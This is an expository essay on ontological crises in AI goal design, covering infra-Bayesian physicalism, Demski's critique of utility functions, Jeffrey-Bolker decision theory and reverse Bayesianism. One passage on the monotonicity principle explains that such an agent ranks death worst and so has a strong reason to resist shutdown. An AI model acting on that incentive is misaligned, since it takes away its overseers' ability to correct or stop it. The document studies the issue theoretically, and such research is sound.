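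Some quantities look definable, such as the share of all matter in human form, the computing capacity of the universe, or its total amount of consciousness, but none makes an attractive goal. An agent that maximised consciousness might prefer 10 billion people in unbearable suffering to 9 billion happy ones. Tegmark also regards humans as a historical accident, not the best solution to any physics problem, so an agent with such a goal could probably do better by eliminating us. He concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal that is both definable and desirable.

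Tegmark is more convincing on whether such goals are desirable than on whether they can be defined. He thinks goals about physical quantities alone are guaranteed to stay well defined as the agent learns, but this holds only if the agent already has the final theory, which he notes physicists do not have. His phrase "quantum effects aside" excludes a change of theory that has already happened. De Blanc's temperature agent had a goal stated entirely in terms of atoms, and that goal was no longer well defined under quantum theory. Tegmark also assumes that a goal must rank complete arrangements of the world, which Demski disputes.

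### Where in the world is the agent?

Even with a final theory, written in terms of fields or particles, an agent could not predict what it is about to see without a bridge rule that locates its webcam in the universe and translates the webcam's state into pixels. A complete rule also translates the agent's commands into the movements of its motors. The designers of the classical-atoms agent wrote its bridge rule by hand, but an agent that discovers its own physics has to discover the rule as well.

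In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) treats this as part of a wider problem called naturalised induction, or how an agent should learn about a universe that contains and computes the agent. Bensinger contrasts naturalised reasoners with "Cartesian" ones such as AIXI, which assume a strict boundary between themselves and their environment.

AIXI-tl, the finite version of AIXI, still cannot represent a world that contains it. It considers only environments that take at most *t* computing steps per turn, but it needs more than *t* steps per turn to go through them all. Any universe that contains it must therefore also take more than *t* steps per turn, so, as Soares points out, the agent gives zero probability to its own existence.

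He also describes a game that AIXI's framework can't represent. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or it can do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent's processor gets too hot. The agent's reward then depends on how much heat it gives off while choosing an action, but an environment in AIXI's framework receives only the action.

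According to Soares, a theory of naturalised induction would have to specify which universes contain a given agent, what counts as success when the agent can alter its own sensors, and which universes count as simple. Even with such a theory, a designer who wanted diamonds would still have to identify them in the agent's model.

Several researchers have tried to make AIXI part of its environment. Wyeth and Hutter favour a version whose hypotheses can include agents as powerful as itself, though it still assumes unlimited computing power. They are less convinced by Orseau and Ring's earlier proposal, in which the agent is just a collection of bits in the universe's computation, because it assumes so little. These proposals address how an agent in the world can predict and plan, but not how to write a goal about diamonds.

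### The cost of a bridge rule

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) argues that bridge rules distort an agent's reasoning. The laws of physics may be short, but a bridge rule that picks out one camera among all the matter in the universe is probably longer than those laws. Preferring simple hypotheses therefore helps the agent less than it should.

Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera, so that every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics continues as usual. Another is that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles whenever all the pixels are black. The second hypothesis is absurd as physics, since nothing is special about one camera, but an agent that describes the world through its own observations can express "all pixels black" very briefly.

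If the exception takes 20 extra bits, the agent gives it about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. No earlier experience can lower that ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until the towel lands. If the agent had to describe the camera in terms of particles, the exception might take 10,000 extra bits, and its relative weight would be 2<sup>−10,000</sup>. These figures are invented, but the gap would be large for any real camera.

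Kosoy and Appel dispute the reply that a few thousand extra bits hardly matter. They argue that practical learners can do far worse than an ideal learner, which makes only about as many mistakes as the right hypothesis has bits. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right password of *n* bits may need around 2<sup>n</sup> attempts, or about a million for 20 bits. They add that a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count evolution's explanation of why it exists as evidence for the theory.

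### Beliefs about physics and programs

Kosoy and Appel want hypotheses that describe the universe without giving the agent a special place in it. Because the agent is smaller than the universe, it can't hold a complete description of the universe, and none of its hypotheses will be exactly right. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent a belief as a set of probability distributions. The agent scores a policy by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

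Kosoy gives an example in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent sees a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered ones follow a rule and the odd-numbered ones follow no pattern it knows. If it wrongly assumes that the odd bits are fair coin flips, it may never learn the rule for the even ones. An agent whose set of distributions includes every distribution over the odd bits assumes nothing about them, so they can't mislead it.

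Each hypothesis describes the physical state of the universe in its own terms, such as tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. It also describes the output of every program that might matter. The agent can't run every program, so it is uncertain about outputs and may not know, for example, whether a certain large number is prime. A hypothesis can connect physical states to program outputs, for instance by implying that the number on a calculator's screen is the true output of the calculation.

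Let Φ be the set of possible physical states and Γ the set of possible assignments of outputs to programs. The bridge transform takes a belief about Γ and Φ and works out which programs the universe runs:

$$\text{belief over }\Gamma\times\Phi\;\longrightarrow\;\text{belief over }\Gamma\times 2^{\Gamma}\times\Phi$$

The new middle term is α, the set of assignments that the physical facts leave open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates it with 7 × 9. If every assignment in α gives 63, the universe has run that calculation. If one gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

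Informally, a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. The agent uses the same test to find itself. It knows its own source code, which maps a history to an action. Suppose a hypothesis implies that the world would look different depending on which hand this code raises when its input is a red room. The hypothesis then predicts that the agent will see a red room, and the agent needs no separate bridge rule.

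The utility function takes as input what programs output and which of those programs the universe runs, but not the physical state.

### A universe with one lamp

Suppose a universe contains only a lamp, and only one program matters. The program outputs 1 or 0, and the agent doesn't know which.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

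Whatever the output, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1. These add up to 0.3. We can therefore describe the lamp as ignoring the program 30% of the time and displaying its output exactly the other 70%. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform gives the same answer. The probability that the universe does not run the program is at most one minus the total variation distance between the two rows:

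$$1-\tfrac12\big(|0.9-0.2|+|0.1-0.8|\big)=0.3$$

In a second universe, the lamp is on half the time whatever the program outputs. Nothing depends on the program, so the universe may not run it. Suppose an agent can choose between these universes and gets a utility of 1 if the program runs and 0 otherwise. Its worst-case utility is 0.7 in the first universe and 0 in the second, so it chooses the first.

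Now suppose the agent discovers that "on" covers two different states, bright and dim, and that the first universe really works like this:

| | Bright | Dim | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the output is 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The rows now overlap by only 0.2, so the program runs with probability at least 0.8, and the first universe is worth 0.8. The agent has replaced its physics and revised its estimate, but it did not have to translate the utility function, because the function never referred to the lamp. If bright and dim had occurred in the same proportions whatever the output, the estimate would have stayed at 0.7. A more detailed description of the same universe can raise this minimum but can't lower it.

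The same holds for any change of physics. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, while Γ stays the same because it concerns only mathematics. When a reader asked how the framework identifies the right ontology, Kosoy replied that it does so by asserting that facts about programs are the right ontology. Ogren points out that using this ontology also makes it possible to compare the preferences of agents with different sensors, because their utility functions have the same domain.

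### Diamonds as computations

Kosoy and Appel considered keeping utility over physical states and adding a map from each hypothesis's states to a fixed set of states that the designers value, much like the map in Kosoy's review of *The Pointers Problem*. They rejected this approach because the map is a bridge rule. An agent with such a map could take seriously the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant doubles when all the paperclips are red.

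To specify diamond in Kosoy and Appel's framework, designers choose a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition and write a program that simulates it. A possible history full of diamond counts as real if the universe runs the computations that simulate it. Definitions based on classical chemistry and on quantum mechanics might agree in our universe but differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel see no single right choice. They leave open what to do if the theory involves chance.

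A simulated diamond is then as good as any other. Kosoy accepts this and finds that it removes some old puzzles about whether we live in a simulation. Filan asked about a quantum universe containing a computer that simulates classical physics, and a classical universe containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. Kosoy agreed that her agents could not prefer one to the other, although a person could.

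The construction also scores the agent by the best history that the universe runs. If a computer had already simulated a history with more diamond than the real world would ever contain, making real diamonds would not raise the score. An agent would build the computer if simulating such a history took fewer resources than growing real diamonds.

The old problem can also return. Kosoy and Appel note that a universe may not run the computations that define diamond. Suppose the designers write their simulation in terms of classical atoms and the universe turns out to be quantum. Ordinary diamonds then count only if something in that universe depends on the outputs of the classical program. If nothing does, the utility function still has a value, but the agent ignores the diamonds, as the classical-atoms agent did.

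### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy and Appel describe a different drawback of their framework, the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. The principle follows from a limit of the bridge transform, which can show that a universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because a closer look might always reveal some finer detail that depends on the program.

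| | First universe | Second universe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the program runs | 0.7 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Worst-case utility if the agent wants it to run | 0.7 | 0 |
| Worst-case utility if the agent wants it not to run | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a program simulates a person in agony, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if the program does not run. In both universes the worst case is that the program runs, so the agent has no reason to prefer the second universe, where nothing visible depends on the program. An agent in this framework can prefer one output of a program to another, but it can't prefer that the program not run, so the framework can't represent the wish that a certain person's suffering not exist.

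In an example of Kosoy's, a selfish agent has only two possible experiences, a red room and a green room. It must rank experiencing neither as the worst outcome and experiencing both as the best, however much it dislikes green. Death is the worst possible outcome for any selfish agent of this kind, so it has a strong reason to resist being shut down. For an unselfish agent of this kind, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and it cannot rank any world as worse than nothing existing.

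Most people would disagree with that last point, and Kosoy and Appel call it an odd state of affairs. They think the most plausible explanation is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution never required us to be. They also consider whether the formalism is wrong, whether an agent that prefers death really expects some kind of afterlife, and whether we should accept the principle. A year later, Kosoy still regarded the conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

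Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical harm might be small. An AI that learned a person's values in this form would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but something must already have gone badly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them terrible, because only the best one affects its score. Kosoy and Appel see little incentive for it to do this, but the AI would still have no reason to prevent a terrible world that arose as a side effect of a good one.

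### Removing the principle

Ogren presents a revision, based on Kosoy's mathematics, that drops the monotonicity principle. The original transform allows for every program that might be running. The revised, "conservative" transform starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis permits, so in effect it treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis requires it. The program in the first lamp universe then runs with probability 0.7, and the one in the second doesn't run. An agent that wants to prevent the agony gets 0.3 from the first universe and 1 from the second, so it chooses the second.

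Under the original transform, an agent that learns more can only narrow down the possibilities. The revision loses this useful property, as Ogren shows with a counterexample in a universe with a single physical state. If the agent knows nothing about a program's output, the conservative transform implies that the program certainly isn't running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, which the agent had ruled out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021 but rejected it because they expected the loss of this property to interfere with learning.

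It isn't yet clear how much it interferes, since neither version has a developed theory of learning. Kosoy told Filan that the original work contained no proven bounds on an agent's losses, only ideas that should lead to simple bounds. Ogren calls the missing learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Without it, nobody can show that an agent would find the right physics without excessive losses, and an agent that never found it could act badly even if its goal were well defined.

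Quantum mechanics tests the approach on real physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* translates the theory into a hypothesis of the required form, though it describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". As Kosoy explained it to Filan, the universe measures every quantity at once. Each quantity has its usual quantum probabilities, but the set of distributions leaves the correlations between quantities completely open. She believed that the bridge transform would then reproduce the usual predictions, though she had worked out the details only for simple cases. Several of the later proofs rely on the monotonicity principle, so Ogren lists treating quantum mechanics without that principle as a subject for further research.

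## Does an agent need a utility function over complete worlds?

Tegmark assumed that a goal must rank complete arrangements of particles, and Kosoy's utility function takes as input a complete account of what the universe computes. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that an agent can have coherent preferences without a utility function over complete worlds.

Demski calls the view he argues against "reductive utility". On this view, a rational agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, and each world is one physical configuration of the universe. A utility function gives every world a number. The function is also computable, so a program could calculate the utility of any world from its description, to any desired accuracy. Demski had not seen anyone defend the whole view in writing, though he thinks many people assume a good part of it. He later conceded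 that he had made it more extreme than necessary.

### Demski's objections

Demski would rather start from the agent than from the universe, as the first tenet does. People had beliefs about tables long before they had any about quarks, and they infer both from experience. If beliefs are about whatever the agent can think about, tables and quarks have equal standing. The agent also doesn't need a description that settles every question. Someone describing a room, for example, can always add more detail.

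Demski objects that the second tenet requires the utility function to do too much. If worlds are arrangements of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function must contain a procedure for detecting beauty in quarks. The diamond maximiser had the same difficulty detecting carbon. Demski thinks an agent only needs to evaluate the events it is considering. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

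He argues against the third tenet with the example of a button that someone must press once, on any day they like. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a world as a string of digits, with a 0 for each day before the press and a 1 for the day of the press. A program that outputs −10 after reading 1,000 zeros would be wrong about a world in which the press comes on day 1,001, which is worth 10. If the program instead waits until it finds a 1, it never outputs a value for the world without a press. So no program can compute this utility function, although the preference is easy to understand.

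An agent can still act on the preference if it can estimate the probability of an eventual press. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that the press never comes, 1/4 that it comes on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. After *n* days without a press, the probability that one will ever come is 1/(1 + 2<sup>n</sup>). The expected utility is therefore 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and −6 after two. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses at once.

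In a review of the essay, Kosoy doubts that this works in general. Suppose someone picks a random computer program at the start and presses the button on day *n* if the program halts at step *n*. This process is easy to simulate day by day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. Kosoy also questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity requirement would also rule out the button preference.

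Computability matters least of the three for an agent whose model of physics changes. The diamond maximiser's count of carbon atoms failed even though it was computable.

### Desirability without worlds

Demski's alternative is the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. The agent gives both a probability and a desirability to propositions, such as "it will rain". Its own actions are propositions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the averaging rule that connects the two kinds of number:

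$$\mathrm{Des}(p)=\sum_i \mathrm{Des}(p_i)\,P(p_i\mid p)$$

Here the *p<sub>i</sub>* are the different ways *p* could be true, exactly one of which holds if *p* does. Suppose *p* is "there is a diamond in the box". If there is one, it has a 70% chance of being large (desirability 10) and a 30% chance of being small (desirability 5). The desirability of *p* is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5.

The agent could then divide "large" into "large and clear", worth 12, and "large and flawed", worth 8. If the two are equally likely, "large" is still worth 10 and *p* 8.5. The agent can keep making such divisions forever, because Jeffrey's theory has no last level of complete outcomes from which all other values must come.

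Leonard Savage's better-known theory, from 1954, does need outcomes that specify everything that matters. If lemonade is better in hot weather, "I drink lemonade" is too vague, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". Savage's agent must also rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including one that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that this is a poor fit for an agent within the world, because such an agent should be able to have beliefs about its own choices and should not have to rank things it considers impossible. Jeffrey's theory meets both conditions.

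Bolker proved that an agent's preferences fit the averaging rule if they satisfy a few conditions. The main one is that if *p* and *q* exclude each other, the agent can't rank "*p* or *q*" above both or below both. Another is a technical condition about equally probable propositions, of which Jeffrey wrote, "The axiom is there because we need it". The agent must also be able to divide every proposition into more specific ones, for example by adding the result of a coin toss.

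An agent's preferences do not always determine its probabilities and desirabilities. Suppose an agent gives "the vaccine is spoiled" a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −2, and "the vaccine is usable" a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 3. If we multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + 0.1 × its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor, the probabilities become 0.48 and 0.52, and the desirabilities become −2.5 and about 2.3. As long as no proposition has a desirability of −10 or less, the new numbers rank all propositions exactly as the old ones did, but now the vaccine is more likely to be usable than spoiled. This ambiguity is a drawback for anyone who hopes to infer an agent's beliefs and values from its preferences alone, though some philosophers see nothing wrong with it, and further conditions can remove it.

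### The same diamond under new physics

Suppose an agent assigns a desirability of 10 to "there is a diamond here" and is 99% sure that any diamond consists of indivisible atoms. It splits the proposition into two cases, one where the diamond's atoms are indivisible and one where they have nuclei, and assigns 10 to each. Evidence for the nucleus then lowers its confidence in indivisible atoms to 1%. The desirability of the original proposition was 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10 before the discovery, and it is still 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 10 = 10 afterwards.

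A second agent could assign a value of 0 to a diamond made of atoms with nuclei. For this agent, the desirability falls from 9.9 to 0.1, and it behaves much like the diamond maximiser. Both agents obey the averaging rule, but Yudkowsky's principle for rescuing a utility function would favour the first. Jeffrey's theory makes the first agent easy to describe, because the value of a diamond need not come from its parts, but the theory also allows the second.

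The first agent must also recognise diamonds under the new description. Suppose it could build a lattice of atoms with six protons each. If the agent is 95% sure that the lattice would be a diamond, and anything else is worth 0, building it is worth 9.5. If the agent never connects the lattice with diamonds, building it is worth almost nothing. The step that Arbital calls rebinding has moved from the utility function into the agent's beliefs. This is some progress, because the agent can test its beliefs, for example by comparing the lattice's hardness with that of known diamonds. But no test would show whether a lattice of carbon-14 should count as diamond.

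Kosoy agrees that the problem of ontology is real but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers only "some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions and how it updates their desirability after an observation. It would also need a proof that such agents do well. Kosoy adds that the theory isn't necessary, because infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses the problem and keeps a utility function.

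The question about updating has a partial answer. When an agent learns that *e* is true, the desirability of *p* becomes the desirability that "*p* and *e*" had before. But this works only if the agent could already express *e*, so the question about language is harder. An agent with only classical physics has no proposition about protons, although the example above assumed that it did.

Demski hopes to fill the gap with logical induction, a method of revising expectations so that nobody can exploit them too easily with bets. The agent would then need no utility function, only expectations that it keeps revising. He admits that such an agent might put off pressing the button forever if delay had some benefit, always believing that it would press it eventually.

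### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists and philosophers call the discovery of possibilities one had not conceived of "awareness growth". Bayes' rule doesn't cover it, because new evidence can only rule out or reweight possibilities already on the agent's list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, consider discoveries that make the list longer. Columbus, for example, could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent that nobody in Europe knew about.

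An agent's model of the world can also change when it learns of a new link between familiar things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever but gave no probability to a connection between them. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, however strong the evidence.

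Karni and Vierø's rule preserves the ratios between the old probabilities. Suppose an agent gives two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then discovers a third and gives it 0.1. The first two shrink to 0.54 and 0.36, so the first is still one and a half times as likely as the second. If the agent later ruled out the third state, Bayes' rule would restore 0.6 and 0.4, hence the name "reverse Bayesianism". When a discovery splits an old state into finer ones, the parts share its probability, so 0.6 might become 0.45 and 0.15.

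The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new state should get. If it got 0.3, the others would get 0.42 and 0.28. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the result to discoveries that also eliminate old states. A change in physical theory would usually need this extension, since evidence for the nucleus also counts against indivisible atoms.

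### When the ratios should change

A new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house after the partner said she had to work late. Suppose this person gives an affair a probability of 0.8 and a warm friendship 0.2. Another friend then suggests a possibility the person hadn't considered, that the two might be planning a surprise party. The person might now give 0.5 to friends planning a party, 0.1 to friends meeting for some other reason and 0.4 to an affair. An affair was four times as likely as friendship and is now less likely than friendship, and this change doesn't seem irrational.

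Steele and Stefánsson's scientific example is closer to an ontological crisis. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer moves. Their relative confidence in the possible answers changed once they learned of Einstein's special relativity. A defender of the rule could say that "speed of light" expresses a different proposition after the discovery, so the old ratios don't apply. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc. By the same reasoning, an agent couldn't carry over the value of "there is a diamond here", because that too would become a different proposition.

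They suggest that a weaker form of the rule might hold when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between two old ones. But they doubt any general principle of minimal change exists. In their view, the agent replaces its old space of possibilities with a new one, and each old proposition may relate differently to all the others.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a pair of cases that also defeat the weaker form. In one, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think that either man is equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be a second tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. With some invented numbers, reasonable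 reactions might look like this:

| | Before | After | Ratio that stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 | Heads to tails |

Before the discoveries, "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" had the same probability, as did "tails" and "lion". Keeping every ratio the same would keep each pair equal, so the second tenant and Stonehenge would both get probability zero. The weaker rule works for the shower but not for the coin. It keeps heads as probable as lion, so heads would fall to 0.4 and tails would rise to 0.6, although the coin is fair.

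The two cases have the same formal structure, so no rule based only on the old probabilities can treat both correctly. Mahtani thinks the difference comes from attitudes that people already have towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. For example, a second tenant would hardly surprise a first-time visitor to a communal building, but would astonish a close friend who had often stayed in the flat.

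Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani's cases by having the agent first revise which propositions it is aware of, and only then extend its probabilities to them. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can already handle awareness growth by treating it as an increase in the ability to draw distinctions. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that even a slight doubt about one's old probabilities can change the ratios between them. In his model, an agent weighs several sets of probabilities and acts on the single most likely one. Suppose it gives 90% to an even split and 10% to a two-to-one split. A discovery might divide the even split into ten more detailed versions with 9% each, while the two-to-one split still has one version with 10%. The agent then switches to the two-to-one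 split, although it has learned nothing that favours it.

### What happens to utilities

Most of this work concerns beliefs, but Karni and Vierø do have a rule for utilities. Under this rule, which they call invariant risk preferences, a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks gambles over outcomes it already knew. Suppose usable vaccine is worth 10, weakened vaccine 4 and spoiled vaccine 0. The agent is then indifferent between weakened vaccine and a gamble with a 40% chance of usable vaccine and a 60% chance of spoiled vaccine. It should remain indifferent after it discovers a fourth outcome. The new utility function therefore gives the old outcomes the same values as before and can give the new outcome any value.

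*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that research on games between partly unaware players implicitly makes the same assumption. Schipper reports that he tested this assumption in a 2017 experiment and could not reject it. But the participants only became aware of extra prizes in lotteries, which is a much smaller change than learning that souls don't exist.

The assumption also doesn't cover the hardest cases in an ontological crisis. Karni and Vierø allow for new outcomes, new actions and new links between them, but they don't allow an old outcome to split into several. For example, keeping the old value of "cold" doesn't determine the separate values of usable and frozen vaccine.

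Mahtani's coin suggests a further difficulty, because two descriptions that an agent treats as equivalent can later differ in desirability, just as they can in probability. Before the discovery of the nucleus, an agent might treat "diamond" and "lattice of indivisible carbon" as equivalent and value both at 10. After the discovery they are no longer equivalent, and the agent can't tell from the two old values which one it should go on valuing.

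Some agents expect to discover things they can't yet describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) assign a utility to consequences that the agent can't yet imagine and that may not exist. This utility could make an agent more or less willing to explore, but it wouldn't show what a particular discovery was worth once the agent had made it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) also describes an agent that knows its causal models may be incomplete, but it addresses only the agent's beliefs, not its utilities.

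*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to agents that refine their values. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first, each sees only two options, to divide it or to fight over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing it suits both.

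Their central condition is a reflection principle. An agent's present value for an option *A* must equal the value it expects to give *A* after refining it:

$$U_0(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\big]$$

Refining *A* splits it into two more specific options with utilities *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>. The first has probability *q* given *A*. The agent doesn't yet know these three numbers, so it averages over their possible values.

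Suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 5 and fighting at 4. She expects to find two equally likely ways of dividing it, worth 8 and 2, but doesn't yet know what they are. Their average is 5, as the principle requires. If she acts now, her expected value is 5. If she thinks first and can then choose between the two, she gets 8. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility.

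This gives an agent a reason to welcome some changes that Everitt and colleagues' safe agent would resist. The arborist treats her refined values as a better account of what she already wanted.

The principle can also make an agent more careful before a discovery. Suppose the agent in the cold store values "cold" at 10 but thinks there is a 5% chance that half of the cases it calls "cold" will turn out worthless. The expected value of "cold" after refinement is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75, so the agent should already value it at 9.75. It might then give up a little value to inspect the vaccine before making the store any colder.

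London and Mohseni restrict their model to changes that specify more precisely what an agent is already committed to, and exclude experiences that transform its preferences. In an ontological crisis, it may be unclear which of these has happened. The reflection principle limits what the agent can expect on average before a discovery, but it doesn't determine what the agent will value afterward. Once the agent learns that "cold" includes frozen vaccine, it could value the frozen vaccine at 0 or at 10 without violating the principle, if it had given both outcomes enough weight beforehand.
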